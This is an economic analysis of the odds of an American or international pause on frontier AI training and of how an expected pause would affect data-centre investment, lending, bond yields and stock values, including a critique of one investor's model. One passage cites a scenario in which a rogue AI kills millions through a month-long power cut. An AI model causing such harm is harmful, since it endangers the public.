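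Prediction markets tend to overestimate small probabilities of events a few years away. A trader who thinks a 5-cent contract is worth 1 cent can bet against it, but must tie up 95 cents for two years or more to earn 5 cents. That is a total return of about 5%, and a government bond may pay better unless the exchange adds interest.

A market also pays nobody if AI kills everyone, so its price reflects only the futures in which traders survive. The distortion is probably small here. Suppose a pause has a 10% chance of happening, and humanity's chance of survival is 95% with a pause and 85% without one. If humanity survives, the chance that there was a pause is about 11%, so a trader would pay about 11 cents, rather than 10, for a contract that pays $1 if a pause happens.

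### What odds the evidence supports

The evidence supports a 5–12% chance of an American pause, meaning a federal halt or cap on frontier training across the industry before 2029. The lower half of that range comes from Sentinel's figures. The upper half accounts for the Democratic majorities and for routes to a pause that the question about the Senate didn't cover, such as an agreement between Trump and Xi.

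Most of the probability of a pause depends on a shocking event happening first. Wiblin guesses that changing Trump's mind, or overriding his veto, will take an event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation together. If such an event has a 20% chance of happening before 2029, and a 30% chance of leading to an industry-wide pause if it does, it contributes 6 percentage points. In the other 80% of cases, a 2% chance of a pause adds 1.6 points, for a total of 7.6%. These inputs are guesses, but they show how the forecast could quadruple in a day, from 7.6% to 30%, if such an event happened.

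The chance of an international pause before 2029 that includes both the United States and China is perhaps 2–5%. It can't be more likely than an American pause, because it would include one, and neither government has agreed in writing to any limit. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the AI security company Gladstone AI, think a treaty has no realistic chance because the Senate would have to ratify it. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they told Shapira that they expect the two presidents to negotiate directly after a rogue AI has killed people, for example through a month-long power cut that causes two million deaths. They also say the technology to check China's compliance with confidence does not exist yet, so the two leaders might agree to stop and then be unable to trust each other.

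Federal requirements for audits, safety tests or incident reports are much more likely, at about 50–70% before 2029. Metaculus forecasters gave compulsory safety checks a 35% chance a year before the events that put AI on Congress's agenda. Wiblin expects that some bipartisan measures could win 70 to 90 votes in the Senate, more than enough to override a veto there.

The odds of an emergency order against one company fall between these, at perhaps 10–20%, because Congress would first have to create the power and a cabinet secretary would then have to use it. Such an order is the most likely federal response to an accident that officials can trace to a single AI model, much as regulators grounded the 737 Max and left other aircraft flying.

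## How can an expected pause cut investment before any law is passed?

Builders and lenders act on what they expect, so the prospect of a pause can reduce AI investment even if Congress never votes for one. It lowers the expected income from a new data centre, gives the owner a reason to wait, leads investors to demand a higher return and makes loans harder to get. When the odds of a pause are low, the reason to wait reduces investment more than the other three effects do. In the example below, a company that could wait a year for a decisive vote would do so if the chance of a pause were above about 14%, even though building immediately would still make money on average if the chance were 60%.

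### Lower expected income

A data centre is worth building if the present value of its income is greater than its cost. Its net value, *V*, is

*V* = *Y*₁/(1 + *r*) + *Y*₂/(1 + *r*)² + … + *Y*ₙ/(1 + *r*)ⁿ − *C*

where *Y*₁ is the income expected at the end of the first year, *r* is the discount rate and *C* is the cost. In words, discount each year's income for the delay, add up the results and subtract the cost.

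Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and earns $30 million at the end of each of five years, after which its chips are worthless. Investors discount future income at 10% a year. A pause would halve income in years 3 and 4, because customers who were training models would stop renting.

| Year | Income | Present value | Income with a pause | Present value with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 27.3 | 30 | 27.3 |
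| 2 | 30 | 24.8 | 30 | 24.8 |
| 3 | 30 | 22.5 | 15 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 30 | 20.5 | 15 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 30 | 18.6 | 30 | 18.6 |
| Total | 150 | 113.7 | 120 | 92.2 |
| Total minus cost | | 13.7 | | −7.8 |

The pause reduces the return by $21.5 million, turning a $13.7 million profit into a $7.8 million loss. If the chance of a pause is *p*, building now is worth $(13.7 − 21.5*p*) million on average. That reaches zero when *p* is 13.7/21.5, or about 64%.

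By this calculation, a 10% chance of a pause should hardly affect the owner's decision, because the project is still worth $11.6 million. But some projects are much closer to breaking even. One that was worth only $1 million more than its cost would stop being worthwhile if the chance of a pause reached about 5%, so even a small chance should lead companies to drop a few projects.

Chipmakers have more to lose from a pause than data centres that are already running, because they depend on new construction, while existing centres can keep their inference customers. Erik Kratz, an investment manager quoted in Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026), called chip suppliers the layer "most exposed to a slowdown in the rate of capability improvement". Limits on construction would hurt them too. UBS analysts estimated that possible construction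 pauses put around 30% of the data-centre capacity due to be added in the United States in 2028 at risk, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026). An investor would still have to multiply that 30% by the chance of the pauses happening to get an expected loss.

### The value of waiting

Now suppose the company can build today or in a year, when its permit runs out. Congress will vote on the pause just before then, and its decision will be final.

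If Congress rejects the pause, the company builds. The project is then worth $13.72 million a year from now, which is 13.72/1.1, or $12.48 million, today. If Congress approves the pause, the company builds nothing, because the new centre would lose money. Waiting is therefore worth 12.48 × (1 − *p*), and building now is better only when

13.72 − 21.51*p* > 12.48 − 12.48*p*

1.24 > 9.03*p*

*p* < 14% (approximately)

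At a 20% chance of a pause, building now is worth $9.4 million on average and waiting is worth $10.0 million. The company gains only about $0.6 million by waiting, but that is enough for a modest chance of a pause to delay $100 million of construction by a year. The spending will probably still happen, since there is an 80% chance that the company builds after the vote.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, worked out the general rule, long before he chaired the Federal Reserve. It applies to investments that nobody can undo. A company should invest now only if

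cost of delay > chance that news will show the investment was a mistake × size of the mistake

The example fits this rule. By waiting, the company gives up $1.24 million if there is no pause and avoids a loss of $7.8 million if there is one, and the two balance when the chance of a pause is 14%. This result doesn't depend on the company disliking risk, and Bernanke showed that even an investor who enjoys gambling should sometimes wait.

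He also found that bad news affects the decision to wait much more than good news does. In the example, an extra $1 million of loss under a pause adds the full $1 million to what waiting could save. An extra $1 million of profit without a pause adds only $0.09 million to the cost of waiting, since the company would still earn the profit a year later. Optimism about AI's long-run returns therefore does little to stop companies from delaying investment.

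Economists call this benefit the option value of waiting, because the right to build later resembles a financial option. The standard textbook on the idea is Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In simulations, McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* found that it may be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. The example data centre's benefits are only 1.14 times its cost.

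A company gains by waiting only if it will learn something soon. Bernanke pointed out that uncertainty doesn't affect when companies invest if nobody expects it to shrink soon. So a vague fear that some future president might order a pause would cut investment mainly by lowering expected income, while a bill with a date for a vote could lead companies to delay projects. After the vote, the delayed projects would go ahead together, and Bernanke expected investment to boom when uncertainty ended.

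One of his examples resembles the choice AI companies face. Energy-exporting countries have formed a cartel, and nobody knows how long it will last. Investors in an importing country can buy machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, but cannot convert one into the other. Investment can collapse even though either kind of machine looks better than holding cash. A company deciding between a huge training site and several smaller inference sites near its customers might likewise hold its money until it knows whether training will stay legal.

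### Why 14% is not a universal threshold

The threshold depends heavily on the cost of waiting. In the example, a year's delay costs the company only the discount on its profit for arriving later. A real company might also lose customers to a rival that built sooner, or miss a shortage of computing power during which it could have charged high rents. If waiting cost $5 million, the company would build now as long as the chance of a pause was below 39%.

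This probably explains why AI companies kept spending through the autumn of 2026. In mid-September, just after the heads of the leading labs had called for a slowdown, BofA Global Research still expected hyperscalers to spend $795 billion in 2026 and $1.08 trillion in 2027, according to Reuters. Invesco, an investment manager, saw no sign that month that Anthropic had changed its investment plans.

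The threshold would be lower if the company could keep its site until the pause ended and build at the end of year 4. The project would then be worth $9.4 million today even if Congress approved the pause, so waiting would be the better choice once the chance of a pause passed about 7%.

Based on the evidence above, a federal pause before 2029 has a roughly 5–12% chance, and the chance that Congress settles the question in any given year is lower. Those odds are too low to make the original company wait, but they are close enough to the 7% threshold that companies with patient landlords and few rivals might already have reason to wait. A serious accident could push the odds past 14% in a day.

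### How the kind of pause changes the decision

The table repeats the calculation for other cases. As in the original example, the company must build within a year or give up the site.

| Case | Lost to a pause ($ million) | Project's value if the pause comes ($ million) | Waiting wins once the chance passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: income halves in years 3 and 4 | 21.5 | −7.8 | 14% |
| Inference customers take half the idle chips | 10.8 | 3.0 | Never |
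| The pause lasts six months, in year 3 | 5.6 | 8.1 | Never |
| The pause has no end date and lasts through year 5 | 30.8 | −17.1 | 7% |
| The company has already spent half the cost | 21.5 | 42.2 | Never |

If inference continues during a pause, the owner can rent idle training chips to companies that serve customers. If half of those chips are rented, income falls by a quarter instead of a half, and the centre is worth building even if a pause is certain. The owner therefore has no reason to wait for the vote. Invesco similarly argued that demand for computing across the industry comes mainly from better models and wider adoption, and expected a slowdown to threaten only the first. However, a pause would release many chips at once, which could lower rents for everybody.

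Investors also can't be sure that a government will spare inference. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order stopped sales to Americans with almost no notice, although officials had not set out to do that.

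The short pause does little harm to investment because companies know when it will end. If they expected a six-month pause but feared that Congress might extend it, their decision would be closer to the one they would make under a pause with no end date, such as the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

A company that has already spent $50 million cannot get the money back by stopping, so it compares only the remaining $50 million with all the future income. Finishing is worth $42.2 million even with a pause. An expected pause on training should therefore stop new projects long before it stops half-built ones. The Senate's data-centre moratorium, by contrast, would halt construction already under way, so a company could spend $50 million and be left with an unfinished building. That risk discourages companies from starting, unless an exemption for completed sites leads them to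 hurry to build.

### A higher risk premium

So far the owner has treated a 10% chance of a pause as exactly 10%. Investors who dislike risk give it more weight if a pause would arrive when they were already losing money elsewhere. They price the project as if the chance were

*p*\* = *pm*/(*pm* + 1 − *p*)

where *m* is how much more an extra dollar would be worth to them with a pause than without one. Suppose a pause would leave investors poorer, so that an extra dollar would be worth 1.5 times as much to them. A 10% chance then counts as 0.15/1.05, or about 14%. That is just enough to make the example company wait, although nobody's forecast has changed.

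Most investors cannot offset this risk with other holdings, because AI companies make up so much of the stock market. In *Political Uncertainty and Risk Premia*, Pástor and Veronesi (2013) modelled how share prices respond when investors do not know which policy a government will choose. They found that this uncertainty raises the return investors demand and makes shares more volatile and more likely to move together. These effects are stronger in a weak economy.

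Part of the reason is that investors normally have some protection in bad times because they expect a government to drop failing policies, and political uncertainty makes that protection less valuable. Trump offers AI investors similar protection while he ties the technology to the stock market, but they can't count on his successor to do the same. A pause after an AI disaster could also come during a wider market fall, when Pástor and Veronesi's model implies the largest premium.

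Analysts usually include the premium by raising the discount rate. If investors demanded 12% a year from the data centre instead of 10%, its value without a pause would fall from $13.7 million to $8.1 million. To avoid counting the same risk twice, analysts include the chance of losing income in the income forecast and raise the discount rate only by the extra return investors demand for bearing that risk.

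A higher premium would be a cost to investors, but it would not show that a pause was bad policy. In another version of the paper, Veronesi and Pástor conclude that one cannot judge a government policy by the stock market's response to its announcement. A pause might push AI shares down even if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

### Dearer and scarcer finance

A lender has no share in a project's success, so it cares mostly about whether the borrower can pay in a bad year. To break even, it must charge an interest rate of

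*i* = (1 + *s* − *dR*)/(1 − *d*) − 1

where *s* is the rate on safe bonds, *d* is the chance of default and *R* is the amount the lender recovers on each dollar after a default. In words, the borrowers who repay must cover the losses on those who don't. With a safe rate of 5% and 40 cents recovered on the dollar, a 2% chance of default requires an interest rate of 6.3%. A 10% chance requires 12.2%.

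Higher interest then makes default more likely, so the lender may limit the loan instead of raising the rate again. Suppose the data centre's owner wants to borrow $70 million at 10% and repay it in five equal annual instalments. Each instalment is $18.5 million, which the owner can easily pay from an annual income of $30 million. During a two-year pause, income falls to $15 million a year, leaving the owner $3.5 million short each year. A lender that insisted on full payment even during a pause would lend no more than $57 million. The owner would have to find the other $13 million elsewhere or give up a project that was profitable on average.

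The hyperscalers can draw on their other businesses. The neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mostly rent out AI chips, depend much more on lenders' confidence. By early November, higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller firms to raise money, according to Ya Libnan, and investors feared that the Democrats' victory would make things worse for them.

CoreWeave's debt was losing value by October 2026, The Straits Times reported in *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles*. Investors were then more worried about slower revenue growth at Anthropic than about a pause. Highly rated companies, led by big technology firms, had already sold about $1.7 trillion of bonds that year, 29% more than by the same point in 2025. John Briggs, a strategist at Natixis, said investors whose AI-linked bonds were falling would be less interested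 in buying new ones. Fear of a pause could cause the same reaction. Companies with loans to renew would be hurt most, since a lender may refuse simply because it expects other lenders to refuse.

AI labs can be exposed in the same way. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a forum post written when investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, argued that a falling market would force labs that depended on outside funding to turn a profit. One reader replied that frontier work could continue at profitable companies such as Google. Anthropic is less vulnerable now because it has raised a lot of cash, but it also owes far more to its cloud suppliers.

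### Would a pause lower interest rates?

If the prospect of a pause lowered interest rates, it would make future profits more valuable and soften the damage to other companies. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, explain why rates might respond. Their starting point is a standard equation in economics, the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

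Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *ρ* measures people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. People who expect to be much richer later see less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more interest. Fear of extinction also pushes interest rates up by increasing *ρ*, because few people save for a future they don't expect to see.

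With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, the interest rate is 2% when the economy grows 1% a year and 31% when it grows 30% a year, the growth rate Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives another reason for rates to rise. If wealthier households will control more of the AI that replaces workers, everyone has a motive to compete for wealth beforehand, and one-year rates could reach 10–16%.

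A pause would reverse these effects by reducing expected growth and perhaps the fear of extinction. Suppose it lowered expected growth, and therefore interest rates, by half a percentage point. If a company's profits grow by 3% a year whatever happens to AI, a fall in its discount rate from 8% to 7.5% would raise its value from 20 to 22.2 times next year's profit, a gain of 11%. But if the pause also cut a company's growth from 3% to 2.5%, its value would remain 20 times profit. Only companies that do not depend on AI for their growth would benefit from the lower rates, which is why Chow and colleagues call the effect of AI on share prices ambiguous.

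The rule also has exceptions. When growth is more uncertain, people save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates, so a pause that made the future more predictable could raise them. Saving might also stay attractive during rapid growth if AI created new goods that people wanted to buy later. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing.

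### What bond prices show

Tests on bond prices mostly contradict the simple prediction that good news about AI raises yields by raising expected growth. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined the yields on US government bonds (the return to a buyer who holds them until they mature) around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner. If good news for AI lowers yields, a pause might raise them and make the damage to other shares worse.

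In a simple version of the Ramsey logic, each release would have lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi are cautious about this reading because other explanations also fit. AI's gains may go to wealthy households that save a lot and buy safe bonds, and AI may also improve the government's finances.

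Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that when the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than government spending, which makes bondholders' claims safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of federal debt and, if investors priced it in fully, lower yields by about 0.7 points. A pause that reduced growth would have the opposite effect. They cite Congressional Budget Office figures showing that 0.1 points slower growth widens the deficit by $388 billion over ten years.

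The result depends on the choice of models. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, bringing the sample to 47. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by roughly as much around open ones, so the overall average was close to zero. He also noticed that the original estimates, added together, implied that releases in 2023 and 2024 had lowered long-term yields by 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. A pause aimed at frontier companies would mostly affect closed models, so the evidence slightly favours a rise in yields, but it is too weak to support a forecast.

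During the scares of autumn 2026, by contrast, bond yields generally fell along with AI shares. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that the ten-year government bond yield fell 0.09 percentage points to 5.10% on 15 October, despite two inflation reports that would normally have raised it. On 5 November, two days after the midterms, investors again bought government bonds as technology shares fell, and some bet on fewer interest-rate rises from the Federal Reserve, according to Bloomberg's *Treasuries Soar as Tech-Stock Selloff Lures Investors to Havens*.

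The falls in US Treasury yields on 5 November suggest a short-term scare. The two-year yield fell by 0.112 percentage points, the ten-year by 0.067 and the thirty-year by only 0.037, according to a Korean market report, 고's *美 국채 금리 급락·달러 보합*. If investors had mainly been lowering their forecasts for growth decades from now, long-term yields should have fallen more than they did. Investors seem to have been seeking safe assets and expecting the Federal Reserve to respond to a weaker economy.

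The fall in interest rates also gave other shares little support. A drop of 0.067 percentage points in the discount rate adds less than 2% to the value of income that arrives in 25 years, and the Dow Jones index, which holds many companies outside technology, lost 3.4% that day. On 14 September, interest rates gave no support at all. The ten-year yield briefly passed 5% while chip shares fell, because investors were worried about oil prices, inflation and government borrowing, according to The Business Times' *US stocks*. A pause would help other shares through interest rates only if nothing else was pushing rates up.

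### Do companies really invest less when policy is uncertain?

Past episodes suggest that companies invest less when policy is uncertain, though it is hard to prove that the uncertainty is the cause. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) built an index from how often newspapers wrote about uncertain economic policy, and checked it against people's readings of 12,000 articles. The American index rises around close presidential elections, wars and budget disputes. When it is high, companies in industries that depend on government policy tend to invest less and employ fewer people, and their share prices move more.

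In their 2015 working paper, Baker and colleagues include infrastructure construction among those industries, which makes their results more relevant to data centres. They also found that unexpected increases in the index came before declines in investment and output in the United States and in a group of 12 large economies.

The working paper said that policy uncertainty "reduces" investment, while the published version says only that the two are associated. The weaker wording is safer because a recession can both reduce investment and cause political turmoil. Comparing industries helps, since a recession affects most of them, but some are more exposed to government decisions than others. The index also mixes many kinds of policy, so it can't show how much AI companies would cut investment for each percentage-point rise in the chance of a pause.

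### When rules encourage investment

Clear safety rules could increase investment if they removed the fear of harsher ones. Kratz told Reuters that "a credible safety framework makes the long-duration capex easier to underwrite", meaning that investors would more readily finance assets that take years to pay off. He also called regulatory overreaction the real risk, so he had moderate rules in mind.

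In the data centre example, suppose the chance of a pause is 30%. Building now is worth $7.3 million on average and waiting is worth $8.7 million, so the company waits. Then Congress passes a law that requires audits and rules out a pause. If the audits cost the data centre $2 million a year, they reduce the project's present value by $7.6 million, to $6.1 million. The company no longer has a reason to wait, so it builds at once, even though the law has made it poorer. If the audits cost only $1 million a year, the project is worth $9.9 million, and the company builds sooner and is better off.

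The argument depends on investors believing that the rules will last. An audit law that did not make a pause less likely would only add a cost. The White House Accord is weak on this point because Congress could replace its voluntary commitments at any time.

The FRONTIER Act would give companies some certainty, since regulators could not lower its size thresholds, but its emergency orders would create a new risk for investors. An order that halved the data centre's income for the full 135 days in year 3 would cost about $4 million, and the centre would still be worth building. But the commerce secretary could renew the order, so lenders would want to know how many renewals a borrower could survive.

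## How much value would a pause destroy?

A two-year international pause would probably cut the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by 18–26% at first and leave it 11–16% lower after a year. Those ranges come from adjusting the most detailed published estimate, in which the investor Peter McCluskey put the initial fall at 27.8%. The economy would lose much less than shareholders, perhaps 1–2% of a year's output.

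### What is exposed

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The government had first reported 3.4% and raised the figure partly because businesses had invested more in AI and software than it had estimated.

Economists disagree about how much US economic growth comes from AI. *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, by the investment firm Apollo, credits AI investment with 1.3 percentage points of roughly 2% growth over three quarters. Bloomberg Economics attributes about half of the past year's growth to it, according to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*. Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, puts the boost at only about 0.3 percentage points in both 2025 and 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful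 motor of economic growth*.

Imports probably explain much of the gap. Gross domestic product measures what a country produces, so a server built in Taiwan is added to American GDP as investment and subtracted as an import. Analysts quoted in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, estimate that imported AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter growth. A pause would reduce those imports along with the investment, so the lower estimates are a better guide to how much American output would fall.

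Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta plan $720–740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), while Alphabet plans $195–205 billion and Meta $135–145 billion (International Business Times, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*). Forecasts of hyperscaler spending in 2027 range from $1.07 trillion (NDTV Profit, *Reverse Crowding Out*) to more than $1.3 trillion (Asianet Newsable, *JPMorgan CEO Sees Hyperscaler Spending Hitting $1 Trillion Next Year*). In September 2025, analysts expected only $495 billion for 2027 (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues 2026, *The macro implications of the AI investment boom*). More than half of the 2027 spending that a pause could threaten was therefore missing from analysts' forecasts in September 2025.

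Technology companies would still have to pay some of their AI costs during a pause. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have almost $2.4 trillion of commitments for leases, energy and similar costs, most of them related to AI, according to NDTV. The hyperscalers also have less spare cash to meet such commitments. NDTV Profit reports a forecast that their capital expenditure will take 90% of the cash from their operations in 2026 and 104% in 2027. They had already borrowed $220 billion in 2026, and AI-related debt makes up about 15% of all American investment-grade debt (bonds that rating agencies consider fairly safe). A pension fund that owns such bonds is exposed to AI even if it holds no technology shares.

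Ordinary savers are exposed through index funds. Seven companies made up nearly 30% of the S&P 500 in December 2025, according to S&P Global (2025). NDTV calculates that 20 companies, most of them tied to AI, produced nearly three-quarters of the index's 93% gain between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and September 2026.

### McCluskey's scenario

McCluskey published his model on his investment blog in May 2026. He supposes that job losses and accidents persuade governments in late 2027 to treat AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. From the start of 2028, an international agency restricts development for two years. Spending on training falls by 90%, and AI improves a fifth as fast as it otherwise would. Cheaper computing power attracts more inference customers, which offsets part of the loss. After the pause, regulation holds progress to half its unrestricted rate.

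He compares this with a future in which nobody regulates AI. In that future, AI revenue grows from $570 billion in 2026 to about $200 trillion in 2040, and economic growth rises to 30% a year.

| Group | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Frontier labs | $3 trillion | 68.9% | 63.9% |
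| AI applications | $4 trillion | 43.6% | 34.1% |
| Other companies | $35 trillion | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Whole index | $72 trillion | 27.8% | 17.6% |

The labs lose the largest percentage of their value, but the hyperscalers lose the most money, $7.5 trillion of the $20 trillion total, because they are much bigger.

McCluskey discloses that he built the model partly out of concern for his own AI shares. About a third of his wealth was in Micron, a memory-chip maker, and he was selling some AI shares each week. He also thinks a pause is more likely than most people do, expects to support one by the time it is politically feasible, and has given money to a group that lobbies for AI rules. These interests could bias the result in different directions, so they don't suggest an obvious overall bias.

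### What drives the result

McCluskey changed one assumption at a time to see how far the index would fall.

| Assumption | Mildest case | Median | Harshest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much economic growth depends on AI | 22.5% | 27.8% | 31.8% |
| How much AI's value depends on new training | 22.2% | 27.8% | 31.2% |
| How fast available compute would grow | 24.1% | 27.8% | 30.8% |
| How strict the rules are after the pause | 24.5% | 27.8% | 30.3% |
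| Length of the pause: 1, 2 or 4 years | 27.5% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| How many easy gains AI still has to make | 27.1% | 27.8% | 28.4% |

The length of the pause hardly affects the value lost, because most of the lost revenue comes after it ends. In the median case, AI companies lose $1.8 trillion of revenue during the pause in 2028 and 2029, and about $540 trillion from 2030 to 2040. The pause years account for about 0.3% of the total, or about 1% if investors discount future revenue at 15% a year.

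In the model, AI revenue at the end of the pause is half what it would have been without one. If it then grew at the unrestricted rate, it would reach about $100 trillion in 2040, still half of what it would have been. But the rules that follow the pause slow its growth, so it reaches only $26 trillion. The model therefore includes both a short pause and a decade of restrictions, and investors who expected the restrictions would value shares lower on the day the pause began.

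Even if looser rules after the pause let AI progress at 75% of the unrestricted rate, the index would still fall by 24.5%, partly because McCluskey assumes investors will panic. Some will sell because they are more nervous, and others because they bought shares with borrowed money that their lenders want back. The index recovers 10 points within a year, more than a third of the original fall, and companies outside AI account for over half of the recovery. All the published tests assume the same size of panic, which probably helps explain why a one-year pause looks almost as bad as a four-year one.

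The two assumptions at the top of the table matter most. The index falls by 18.9% if both take their low values and by 35.9% if both take their high values. The median assumption is that half of AI's near-term value depends on new frontier training. That share may be too low for Anthropic, which depends on better models, and too high for a hyperscaler that can switch its chips to inference.

The recovery of companies outside AI also depends on cheaper borrowing. McCluskey expects interest rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without one, but the evidence from bond prices gives little reason to expect such a drop. If companies outside AI were still down 5% after a year, instead of 0.6%, the whole index would be down 19.8%.

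### Numbers that do not fit

The model's output lists an "implied" loss of $840 trillion in the value of AI companies, alongside an index worth $72 trillion. A loss that large is impossible, because shares cannot lose more than they are worth. It is 7.5 times the present value of the lost revenue, $112 trillion. McCluskey seems to have taken a price-to-sales ratio, which uses one year of sales, and applied it to 13 years of sales at once.

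Multiplying the lost revenue by a profit margin would make more sense. Seven large technology companies kept about 22% of their revenue as profit in the third quarter, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. At that margin, the lost profits would be worth about $25 trillion. The falls for AI companies in the sector table add up to $15.8 trillion, which implies a margin of 14%. The 27.8% headline figure is therefore evidently not based on the faulty one.

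McCluskey also counts the frontier labs as part of the index, although OpenAI and Anthropic were private when he wrote. This counts some losses twice, because Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. Without the labs, the index falls by 26.0% at first and 15.6% after a year.

The starting prices are a more serious problem. McCluskey assumes that investors expect AI revenue to grow by at least 40% every year until 2040, but real investors in 2026 did not. In September, Nvidia's shares cost 16 times its expected profits for the next year, according to NDTV. At a 10% discount rate, that is a fair price for a company whose profits will grow by about 4% a year.

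McCluskey anticipates this objection by saying that he is describing what investors will believe in 2028. But if they came to believe it, AI shares would have to rise a great deal before a pause, and his $72 trillion index is only about 5% above the value NDTV's figures imply for September 2026. A pause cannot take away gains that investors never priced in. Chipmakers' shares could still fall by half, because a pause would cancel orders the companies expect soon.

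A more cautious estimate leaves out the labs and varies the two strongest assumptions between their low and median values. Setting both to their low values shrinks the initial fall by about a third. If the later losses shrink by the same proportion, the index falls by 18–26% at first and 11–16% after a year, a lasting loss of about $7–11 trillion.

### Would AI have grown that fast anyway?

McCluskey's figure of $200 trillion for AI revenue in 2040 is more than the world now produces in a year. AI that produced growth of 30% a year would count as transformative, so his estimate measures the cost of delaying a transformation that may not come by 2040.

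Most forecasters expect something slower. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that analysts expect spending to level off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. In the mildest of three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030.

The companies' spending supports a higher forecast. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that the five largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending. Managers who accept that risk presumably expect very large profits, though managers in earlier booms were often wrong.

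McCluskey also assumes that shares are not in a bubble before the pause. The economist Servaas Storm (2026) argues that the AI boom cannot last even without a pause, because productivity gains will be too small to justify the spending. In *Progress Toward an AI Stock Bubble* (2026), McCluskey wrote that AI shares had been clearly undervalued until March, but that buyers had since become less patient. If a bubble burst before 2028, a pause would destroy less value. If a pause burst the bubble, investors would blame the government for losses they would have suffered later anyway.

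### Shareholders' losses and the economy's losses

Readers of the model objected that it treats the stock market as if it were the economy. When share prices fall, the data centres, software and skilled workers are still there. But people spend less when their shares fall. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that a 20% fall in the S&P 500 would cost about 1% of gross domestic product, mainly because wealthy households would cut back. He expected a sharp slowdown, not a recession.

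On that basis, a fall of 18–26% would reduce output by 0.9–1.3%. Less construction would reduce it further. Capital Economics estimates that a 10% drop in AI spending would take 0.1 percentage points off growth, so a 30% drop might take off 0.3. The total is 1.2–1.6% of output, or roughly $400–500 billion, compared with an initial loss to shareholders of $12–18 trillion. Wall Street firms expect growth of 1.9–2.5% in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*, so a pause in such a year would bring the economy close to a standstill. Defaults and bank losses, which this estimate excludes, could push it into recession.

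Part of the fall in share prices might not be a loss to society. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which a Federal Reserve economist generated with AI, proposes that investors pay extra for AI shares as insurance, because the shares would soar if AI took away the investors' other income. A pause that reduced this danger would make the insurance less valuable, just as a fire policy is worth less once the house has sprinklers.

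Another objection is that money taken out of AI goes somewhere else. AI does seem to be holding back other investment. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that construction of business premises other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, while companies in parts of the country cannot find builders. Computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, after falling for decades. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond also describes some evidence of this effect.

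A pause would release workers, electricity and credit for other uses, but not all at once. An electrician can move from a data centre to a hospital within weeks, but a factory that makes memory for AI chips has few other uses. In McCluskey's model, companies outside AI already recover almost completely within a year, so accounting for the released resources would change his figure for the index little. It would matter more for jobs and output, which he does not estimate.

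### How other estimates compare

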